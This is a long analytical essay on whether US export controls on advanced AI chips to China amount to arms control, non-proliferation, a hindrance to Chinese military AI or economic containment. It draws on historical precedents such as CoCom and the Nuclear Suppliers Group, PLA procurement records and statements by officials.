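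Probably the best argument for calling the chip controls arms control is that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinate what they sell, as a supplier cartel. But the Missile Technology Control Regime was open to its founders' rivals. Russia joined it, and China agreed to follow its rules without joining. China can't join a chip coalition whose purpose is to restrict China. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Technology and Security in the 21st Century*, technology control regimes have served both to control proliferation and to deny technological advantages to adversaries. A cartel that only denies advantages to adversaries has little in common with arms control as Schelling and Bull described it.

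### Five tests

The classic texts suggest five questions to ask of any measure.

1. *Whose capability does it limit?* In arms control a state normally accepts limits on its own forces in order to get limits on its rival's. Schelling thought that giving up some capacity for surprise attack could be a good bargain if the enemy lost the same capacity.
2. *Does the limited side gain anything?* If it gains nothing, the measure serves no shared interest.
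3. *Is the restraint mutual?* It need not be mutual on the first day, but the other side must have something it can do in return.
4. *Is there a stated condition for ending it?* The test moratorium had an obvious one, since either side could end it by testing. A condition tells the rival what its own behaviour will bring.
5. *Can anyone check compliance?* States keep to limits more readily when they can see that others are doing so.

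The last test is the least decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other intelligence to check their first missile agreements, and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections. An article in The Spectator (1962) argued that the real difficulty is sanctions, meaning what the other parties can do about a violation once they find it. The second and third tests should carry the most weight, because shared interest and reciprocity are central to the 1961 definitions.

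### Four hard cases

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. As Larsen and Wirtz explain, the government had decided that these weapons would not improve American security even if other states kept them.

The United States limited its own capability and thought itself better off for it. It set no condition and could not check what Moscow did. Taken alone, the announcement was self-restraint. Another encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, calls this a "unilateral decision" and lists it separately from negotiated limits. But Nixon also backed a British proposal for a worldwide ban, which became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so the announcement counts as a first step in arms control. That step was poorly protected, because the convention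 had no inspections and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own programme.

The word "unilateral" can mislead here, because Nixon's decision restrained the United States itself without waiting for other countries, whereas the chip controls restrain China without its agreement.

States that export nuclear materials and equipment formed the **Nuclear Suppliers Group** after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. They agree on what to sell and on what terms. Like plain denial, the group limits the buyers' capability more than its members' own. But the Soviet Union and its allies helped to develop it, whereas SIPRI notes that the other supplier regimes grew up around a core of American allies. The group also works alongside the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A buyer can meet the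 main condition of sale by opening its nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check compliance. The group is a form of non-proliferation close to arms control, because its rules are part of a bargain that most of the buyers have accepted.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), created in 1949, was the Western body that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A related body, ChinCom, applied controls to China. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom implies for today's controls, CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against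 Soviet trade.

CoCom fails the first four tests. It limited only the communist states, gave them nothing in return, asked for no restraint they could match and set no condition for ending the embargo. Its members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Members could check one another's exports to some extent, but they sometimes found violations too late. In 1987 American investigators established that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

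CoCom also shifted between military denial and economic warfare. Its members meant to block military technology and allow other trade, but during crises such as the Korean War, American officials wanted to undermine the whole Soviet "war economy". In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the US Defense Department, recommended controlling the know-how behind products more than the products themselves. It argued that even computers in ordinary commercial use deserved controls because they made Soviet society more ready to exploit advanced technology, reasoning that could justify controls on almost any modern industry.

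The embargo's effect is still uncertain. In 1978 the official who ran the Defense Department's export controls estimated that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. China does not have this weakness, which is one reason the study gives for expecting the present controls to be harder to sustain.

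**Sabotage.** Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Sabotage fails every test of arms control. It limits only the target's capability and gives the target nothing. Because the attacker acts in secret, it cannot easily tell the target what would make the attacks stop.

An understanding *not* to commit sabotage, unlike sabotage itself, can count as arms control. Schelling's list of tacit arms control included the superpowers' habit of not harassing each other's strategic forces or secretly attacking them undersea. The threat of sabotage could also support mutual restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage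 the attempt. Such a standoff would meet more of the tests for arms control than any single attack, since both sides would be restraining themselves and would know why.

### The chip controls against the tests

The chip controls limit China's compute but not America's. The volume condition for the H200 caps China's purchases at half of what American customers have received, a total that American companies can raise as far as they like. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set unequal limits, fixing the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. But that treaty limited the American and British fleets too, and Japan signed it.

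China gains nothing from the restrictions themselves. It might benefit if they slowed a dangerous race in military AI, but only if the United States slowed down too, which the rules do not require. The countries cooperating on the controls are suppliers, as they were in CoCom. In the trade truce of October 2025, the United States and China exchanged pauses in trade restrictions but did not limit any weapon.

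None of the main rules includes a step the Chinese government could take to have the controls lifted. The conditions for H200 sales apply to sellers and their customers, and a Chinese company could meet all of them without any change in China's military policy. The underlying law doesn't force a review either, because the president's authority under it to impose export controls doesn't expire.

American officials can partly check compliance by requiring laboratory tests and inspecting records, and they can punish exporters who break the rules. But they are checking whether companies obey American law, and China has made no promise for anyone to verify.

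| Measure | Whose capability? | Gain for the limited side? | Mutual? | Condition for ending? | Checkable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Both sides' | Yes | Yes | Yes: the other side tests | Partly |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | America's own | Yes, in Washington's view | Not at first | No | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Mainly the buyers' | Yes: civilian nuclear trade | Among suppliers | Yes: accept inspections | Yes |
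| CoCom | The communist states' | No | Among suppliers | No | Partly: exports only |
| Sabotage | The target's | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Chip controls | China's | No | Among suppliers | No | Partly: sellers and customers |

By these tests, the chip controls are supply-side denial, and their closest precedent is CoCom. This classification does not settle their purpose, because a government can withhold chips to weaken an army, an economy or both, and CoCom's members did some of each. It also does not show that the policy is wrong, since a state may have good reasons to deny a rival something without offering a bargain. The same rules could become one side's contribution to an arms control agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for a limit that both countries accepted.

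### The case for calling them non-proliferation

Some writers on AI policy classify the controls as non-proliferation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the October 2022 rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. The argument rests on comparing advanced chips, the scarce ingredient of a leading AI model, with enriched uranium, the scarce ingredient of a nuclear weapon. Both are hard to make and go into large facilities that outsiders can detect.

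Chips look easier to control in one respect. Belfield reports that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips are restricted.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also compare AI chips with enriched uranium. They want governments to know where the chips are, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is the usual aim of non-proliferation, and Beijing might share it, since it also has reasons to fear terrorists with powerful AI. But that aim fits the existing controls less well, because their main target is a major power that already builds advanced AI. Trying to limit a rival's further progress is closer to an arms race than to non-proliferation.

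Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for uranium than for chips. A state can run civilian reactors on uranium enriched far below weapons grade, so inspectors can allow one use and forbid the other. But the same chip can train a medical model or a military one. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that any regime could contain AI, because it is a general-purpose technology developed mostly by civilian companies. Their doubt applies less to chips than to software, and they list restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify an agreement.

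The more serious objection is that non-proliferation regimes normally rest on a bargain with the states they restrict, and China has received no comparable offer on chips. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers have kept that promise badly, but 188 states had joined the treaty by 2007.

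Belfield partly concedes the point by proposing a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import advanced chips if an international agency confirmed that they regulated AI development safely. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this an unfair divide between haves and have-nots, as they do with the NPT. Belfield's defence is that the controls of 2024 cut China off from advanced chips completely, whereas the agreement would let it regain access by providing verifiable assurances. Washington has since reopened some sales, but without requiring any such assurance from the Chinese government. Belfield's qualifier "beginnings of" is therefore important, because the controls resemble the supplier restrictions in a non-proliferation regime but lack the incentives that would give China a reason to accept them.

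### Legal labels and the AI OVERWATCH Act

US law treats the chips as dual-use goods, not as munitions, which go through a more cautious licensing system. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and National Security*, the State Department has insisted on the active support of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies before a munitions sale goes ahead.

Whether chips are classed as dual-use goods or munitions is weak evidence about whether the policy is arms control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom both restricted dual-use goods, but only the Nuclear Suppliers Group comes close to qualifying as arms control. Moving chips to the munitions list would change which agency approves a sale, but it would not give China any part in the arrangement.

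The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would treat chips more like weapons. Its sponsors proposed a congressional review modelled on the one for arms sales, in which the administration notifies Congress of a major sale and lawmakers have a fixed period to pass a resolution against it. At present Congress mostly learns about chip licences from the administration, and dual-use law mainly gives it powers to obtain information. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and introduced the bill in the House, used the Export Control Reform Act to publish details of licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

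By early December the AI OVERWATCH Act was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee and the House had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

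The AI OVERWATCH Act will become law only if both chambers pass the combined package and the president signs it. According to Faisal, it would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. As described, the ban includes no condition that China could meet to end it.

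## The argument from Chinese military AI

When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the October 2022 rule, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers in three ways. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was using them to speed up decisions and logistics planning and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Weapons designers were using them for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The authorities were using AI to track citizens without regard for their rights. The bureau quoted a 2021 American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It put the chip controls under the legal heading of "regional stability".

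Only part of this concerns military AI. Surveillance of citizens is a human rights issue, and governments were simulating nuclear explosions on supercomputers long before large AI models existed.

President Biden had presented the controls partly as a way to help American industry compete, but in May 2023 the New York Times reported that officials on the National Security Council and in the Pentagon had "a second agenda: arms control". The theory was that the PLA would develop AI weapons more slowly without the chips, which would give governments time to work out rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons. Of the two parts of this plan, only the rules would be arms control in the 1961 sense, which requires restraint that serves both rivals. BIS did not mention such rules among its reasons for the controls.

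The case for slowing the PLA in this way depends on four premises:

1. Militarily important AI needs advanced chips.
2. The PLA gets these chips, and AI models trained on them, from the commercial market.
3. Military-civil fusion defeats controls aimed only at military buyers, so a ban has to cover the whole country.
4. Denying China the chips slows its military AI enough to matter.

The evidence is strongest for the second premise and weakest for the fourth.

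### Which military uses need advanced chips

The chips inside weapons are mostly a separate matter. A missile or fighter aircraft takes years to design and test, so it often enters service with chips several generations old. China can make many of these in factories that the rules don't cover. In October 2022, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the controls were unlikely to affect the Chinese military immediately. A year later, the newspaper's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* carried the same forecast about the second round of controls.

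The premise is more plausible for AI that runs in data centres. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen argues from the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big effort to adopt modern AI. The department's existing computers were completely unsuited to it, so the project had to buy large numbers of AI chips and build its own infrastructure. This took a significant share of a budget that eventually passed $250 million a year. Allen says the PLA ran into the same problem at about the same time, in 2017.

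The PLA's requests for bids are good evidence of what it wants AI for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, pick out targets, track ships and submarines, and attack or defend computer networks. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA is particularly interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, because it hopes to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

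Some of these tasks need far more computing power than others. Bresnick favours strict controls in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), and argues that combining data from many sensors or running large language models takes advanced chips. But Bresnick concedes that several applications, especially in computer vision, do not necessarily need them, so stricter controls would not endanger Chinese military AI "across the board".

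Even for language models, a military needs far fewer chips to use a model than to train one. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. It wanted them for research using two Chinese language models, one of which was a 70-billion-parameter model from the company DeepSeek. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and at two bytes each they take up:

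70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model just fits on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so sixteen can hold eight copies. Developers use thousands of chips to train a model of this size from scratch, but DeepSeek built this one on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Chip controls can't stop the PLA from using models that are already public.

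The first premise is therefore true mainly of training new models and running them on a large scale, and much less so of weapons electronics, image recognition and small research projects.

### What the procurement records contain

The PLA publishes many of its unclassified purchase requests and contract awards, partly to attract new suppliers. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published four months before the first chip rule, searched such records for purchases of AI chips. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined who was winning the PLA's AI contracts. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the business-intelligence company WireScreen, searched for chips by model.

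| Study | Records | Period | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | 66,000 purchase records | 2020 | 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related contract awards | 2023–24 | 1,560 winners; $535.5 million in the 2,090 awards that give a value |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–24 | Mostly small budgets and short deadlines; no major weapons systems |
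| WireScreen | More than 3,800 military and government records | 2019–25 | More than 540 that name a chip model |

In 2020 the PLA was buying American chips almost exclusively. CSET looked for orders of high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei and found none.

The requests continued after the controls began. The A100 appears in 177 of WireScreen's records, more than any other model, although some of these may date from before October 2022, when the chip was still legal to sell. The A800 appears in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force. One cyber unit required servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. WireScreen also found that units often asked for American chips inside Chinese-brand servers, so that the purchase looked domestic.

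The title of WireScreen's announcement overstates what the records show. The records cover requests and awards but not deliveries, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that they can't establish whether the controlled chips reached the military.

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), found a record of Northwestern Polytechnical University buying two H200s in October 2026 from a little-known Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000). The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought the chips for its management school rather than a weapons laboratory, but its cybersecurity school had also rented servers with eight H200s each to adapt and train AI models.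 Another of its institutes had paid to use at least 24 A100s for engineering simulations.

The PLA also benefits indirectly from American chips by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Other requests were for DeepSeek-based systems to command groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda.

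All of this evidence is unclassified, so it leaves out an unknown and perhaps more important share of what the PLA buys. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their data how much the PLA uses American chips, and many of the documents they read require domestic technology. The records show that the PLA still wants American chips and already plans to use commercial Chinese models, but not how much it depends on either.

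### Why the ban covers civilian buyers

Before 2022 the United States mainly tried to keep chips from particular Chinese military users. Allen says American companies reliably followed those rules, but resellers inside China passed the chips on to the military. Military-civil fusion made this worse by strengthening and obscuring the links between commercial companies and the armed forces. Allen concludes that a ban on sales to the whole country was overdue because no seller could be sure where a chip would end up.

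A few months before the first rule, CSET had also judged that controls on particular users would probably not be enough, partly because the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that are not on any restricted list. It proposed controls based on the technical features of chips, but opposed an embargo on chip exports to China, warning that it would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. The October 2022 rule combined the two approaches by leaving weaker chips on sale and imposing something close to an embargo on chips above its technical thresholds.

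The contract awards give this premise some support. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two AI-related contracts and found that nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010 and the vast majority were not under US sanctions, so a blacklist of established defence companies would have missed them.

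But it would have caught many of the largest suppliers, since eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion brought in the newer companies. The policy has been official since 2007, but an army that wants commercial technology may simply buy it. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, bought its chips from Nvidia without a fusion policy. The stronger argument for a country-wide ban is that AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that are easy to resell, whatever Beijing's policy.

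The PLA's use of commercial models makes the problem even harder. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the PLA later used. According to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Moolenaar accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial partner. DeepSeek was using H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell at the time. Even perfect checks on chip buyers would not have kept the finished models from the PLA.

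The main objection is that controls aimed at China's military also harm everyone else. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, accepts that the United States should keep AI chips out of China's military systems but calls cutting off the whole market "a cure worse than the disease". Nvidia alone reported a $5.5 billion loss from the April 2025 restriction on the H20, and ITIF expects the lost sales to help Chinese chipmakers. It prefers controls on chipmaking tools, since "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Those controls may be more effective, but they would still affect civilians, because a Chinese factory without advanced tools can't make advanced chips for hospitals or phone companies either.

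The US government no longer acts consistently on the third premise. Under the January 2026 rule, a seller of H200s must confirm that the customer has no military use for them, the kind of assurance Allen considers worthless in China. In November, Brian Mast's committee published licence data covering approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has designated all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

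McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. But some approved buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). McGuire also spoke of chips "sent to China", when most of them probably never went. Under Secretary Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, BIS argued in 2022 that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were meant for restricted military uses. If that is still true, a seller's assurance about its customer offers little protection.

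### How many chips a military needs

Nvidia rejects the idea that its chips matter to the PLA. When WireScreen published its findings, a spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued in July 2025 that the PLA could not rely on American technology because Washington might cut it off at any time. He also said China already had plenty of computing power (Desmarais, 2025, *China doesn’t need NVIDIA chips for military power, CEO says*).

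"A few dozen" understates what the PLA has sought. The National University of Defense Technology awarded the largest contract in WireScreen's data, worth about $55 million, to a Chinese distributor for a cluster of 474 servers. With eight AI chips per server, a common arrangement, the cluster would have nearly 3,800 chips.

But 3,800 chips is still a small number by industry standards. Reuters has reported that several Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Bresnick cites an estimate that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 as a sign of weakness, since they would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. Yet 3,800 chips would be only about half a percent of Huawei's output. Most known orders are far smaller. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* puts the average contract between Nvidia's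 Chinese partners and blacklisted or military-linked buyers at about $250,000, and not all of those contracts included Nvidia products.

If the military's needs are this small, Beijing can meet them first from whatever chips it has, and everyone else will bear the shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point about Chinese AI in general. China has much less compute than the United States, but it can still concentrate enough on individual high-priority projects to train competitive models. The shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can offer them.

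Defenders of the controls have two replies. The first is that the PLA keeps asking for Nvidia chips even though China has regulations that encourage its military to buy domestic technology, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* notes. Smuggled chips often cost far more than normal and come without a warranty. A buyer who could get an equally good Chinese chip would have little reason to accept those terms. This suggests that American chips are better or easier to use for some purposes, though not that the PLA would be helpless without them.

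The second reply is stronger. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial companies, not the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models, so anything that slows those companies will eventually slow the PLA. On this view, the number of chips the PLA buys for itself matters much less than the number DeepSeek and Alibaba need, which is vastly greater. RAND adds that the largest training runs have grown from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. If that growth continues, even a project with priority access to China's supply may not get enough chips.

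This reply answers the objection about small military needs, but it also changes the purpose of the controls. The United States would be slowing all of Chinese AI to slow the part the PLA uses. In practice, that would be hard to distinguish from economic containment.

Huang also argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. But if the threat of a cut-off is enough to deter the PLA, it should worry Alibaba and Tencent too. Nvidia might answer that a company can accept a risk that an army can't. Nvidia's argument about quantity is better, and doesn't depend on Nvidia's good faith.

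### How much delay

No study has measured how far the controls have set back any Chinese military capability, so the evidence is indirect. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages among suppliers and higher costs, which John Costello, who wrote the report, calls "real friction". But the same records contain requests for controlled chips after each new round of restrictions, and WireScreen concludes that the controls have not cut off the PLA's access. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a more favourable view of the controls in November 2026, finding that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips but that the controls were keeping it behind (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

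*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that export controls can work without stopping all smuggling. Smugglers deliver small, irregular batches, whereas training a large model takes many identical chips running together for weeks. Chinese developers therefore train models more slowly and at greater cost, and the PLA gets new tools for command, autonomy and target recognition later than it otherwise would. This explains well why smuggling cannot fully replace legal sales to a large AI company, but it applies less to a military laboratory that wants sixteen chips, because a small batch is enough.

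The delay also has to come at the right time. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities said the December 2024 controls would not stop technologies on track for 2027, the year by which American intelligence agencies believe Xi has told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan. She thought the controls were probably aimed at capabilities that would be ready in 2035, such as AI that speeds up battlefield responses or weapons development (Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024)). If she is right, the controls would do little in a war this decade, and their value in the next would depend on how quickly China learns to make its own chips.

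Bresnick accepts that the controls are porous and calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". He wants the American military to use that time to protect its forces against Chinese surveillance and to adopt AI quickly. The officials in the New York Times report wanted to use it to write rules. Bresnick's plan is an arms race, but the chip controls are equally compatible with both plans.

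Even if all four premises hold, the argument supports only delaying one side. The controls set no rules on how China or the United States may use AI to choose targets, launch cyberattacks or command drones. Probasco and colleagues, who support the controls, recommend separate talks with Beijing on AI that advises commanders, because errors in these systems could lead to miscalculation in a crisis. They think binding commitments are unlikely.

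## The argument that the aim is economic containment

Any policy that slows Chinese AI as a whole will reduce China's economic growth somewhat. Tariffs, sanctions and arms embargoes also cost their targets money, so economic harm alone does not make a policy economic containment. Those who call the chip controls containment have to show that reducing China's growth is part of the purpose.

### What would count as containment

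Economic containment means trying to hold back a rival's overall growth, whatever the rival's military behaviour. Evidence can bear on both parts of this definition. If the United States is pursuing containment, its restrictions should reach industries that matter mainly because they make China richer, and no change in Chinese military policy should lead it to lift them.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, contrasted the controls with the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals, which he said it would be a mistake to return to (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*). Avoiding that pattern is too easy a standard, because a government can contain a rival while still trading with it. Even CoCom's members meant to allow non-military trade with the Soviet bloc, yet some American officials still used the embargo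 to weaken the whole Soviet economy.

### The largest possible lead

Three weeks before the first chip rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a change in the purpose of export controls. The United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, 2022). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* opens its history of the Biden controls with this speech.

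Nvidia's A100 shows how seeking the largest possible lead differs from the old approach of keeping a fixed one. The chip came out in 2020, and two generations later the B200 had about seven times its total processing performance. By then the A100 would have been a natural candidate for sale to China under the old approach, but it stayed on the control list. A government that wants a fixed lead can allow sales of older chips once it has that lead, while one that wants the largest possible lead never reaches such a point. This is the main reason to suspect containment.

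Sullivan justified the change by calling some technologies "foundational". He described computing as a source of both economic growth and military modernisation, and did not say which mattered more. He also drew a lesson from that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He argued that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. This passage is weaker evidence about China than the new doctrine itself. It sounds like economic warfare, but Russia was fighting a war at the time, and Sullivan went on to talk about degrading battlefield capabilities.

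Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, confirmed in the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the doctrine was meant to last. He said the largest possible lead over China in AI should be "the enduring US policy and our kind of North Star". He argued that America would always be better off further ahead, and should do whatever would slow China down unless that hurt the United States. One reason he gave for wanting to lead was the "tremendous economic benefits". He said officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea as much riskier than a large American advantage.

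Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under Biden, described the same goal but gave a military reason for it. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said the aim was "to sustain as big a gap as we could". He had worked in defence procurement, where officials talk of "technological overmatch", which means never sending American forces into a fair fight. He likened access to the world's best chips to having better radar.

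Seeking an open-ended lead does not prove containment, because armies want open-ended leads too. The United States' refusal to sell China its best radar is not generally called containment. Unlike a ban on military radar, however, a ban on AI chips does considerable harm to Chinese banks and carmakers. The case for containment depends on whether American officials wanted those civilian losses or only tolerated them.

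### Signs that the civilian losses are intended

BIS said the controls had to cover every buyer in China because it could not separate military buyers from civilian ones. A government that believed this would choose a country-wide ban, but so would one that wanted to hold back China's civilian economy, so the scope of the ban alone doesn't show which motive was behind it.

Some arguments for tighter rules are partly about limiting China's civilian growth. Rhodium Group warned in 2025 that selling the H20, a chip that runs trained models well, would ease a bottleneck in spreading AI across China's economy and especially help Beijing build on its strengths in manufacturing and logistics. Rhodium is a research firm, however, and no official quoted here has made this argument so directly.

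The interviewer asked Estevez whether he had expected to keep the controls forever, or whether Beijing could have done something to get them loosened. He replied that the controls "are good until the Chinese can produce something as good", after which there would be no point in having them. He did not mention any change to China's armed forces, nuclear arsenal or Taiwan policy that would get them loosened. He also said that BIS did not expect companies on the Entity List to change their behaviour, although some did and got off the list.

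The United States has not offered to lift the controls in return for better behaviour by China, which fits the second half of the definition. But the same is true of almost any technology that a state keeps from a rival. The United States would not sell China stealth aircraft in return for better behaviour, for example. The lack of such an offer is therefore strong evidence against calling the controls arms control, but only modest evidence for calling them containment.

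The treatment of Huawei outside China is harder to explain on military grounds. In 2025 BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls. Rhodium Group lists this with other measures that would confine Huawei to its home market, including terms in American deals with Gulf states and other partners that would shut Chinese suppliers out of new data centres. When Huawei sells a chip to a data centre in the Gulf, the Chinese army gains no computing power and China has one chip fewer. Blocking the sale makes sense if the aim is to keep revenue and customers from China's leading chip designer. One could reply that Huawei would spend the revenue on better chips and that the army would eventually benefit, but the same reasoning would make almost any Chinese export a military matter.

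### The small yard and the high fence

The Biden administration denied that it was containing China. Its slogan, "small yard, high fence," meant strictly protecting a few technologies while leaving other trade alone. Sullivan (2023) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* that the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and were not the "technology blockade" that Beijing called them. He pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before.

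The rules support him on this. Chips below the thresholds remained on sale, as did most goods unrelated to chips. Chinese factories making older processors for cars and washing machines could generally still buy American tools. Caixin Global's *Why US Chip Curbs on China Could Backfire* (2024) reports that China's share of the world's chip supply had grown despite the controls. That growth doesn't prove that nobody wanted to stop it, because the policy may simply have failed. But a government trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking in general would hardly have let the older, larger part of the industry keep its suppliers.

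BIS also considered extending Entity List restrictions automatically to companies owned by listed firms, a step the Trump administration later took and then suspended. Estevez decided against it, partly because some of these affiliates were harmless and cutting them off would have taken revenue from American and allied companies for no security benefit. An official who wanted to weaken the Chinese economy would have seen the harm to those affiliates as a reason to go ahead.

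Some Americans wanted a broader policy. In a Brookings collection of responses to Sullivan's 2023 speech, Oren Cass, who heads the think tank American Compass, wrote that reducing risk was not enough and that "decoupling is essential". He objected because Sullivan had treated China as a security problem and kept the restrictions small.

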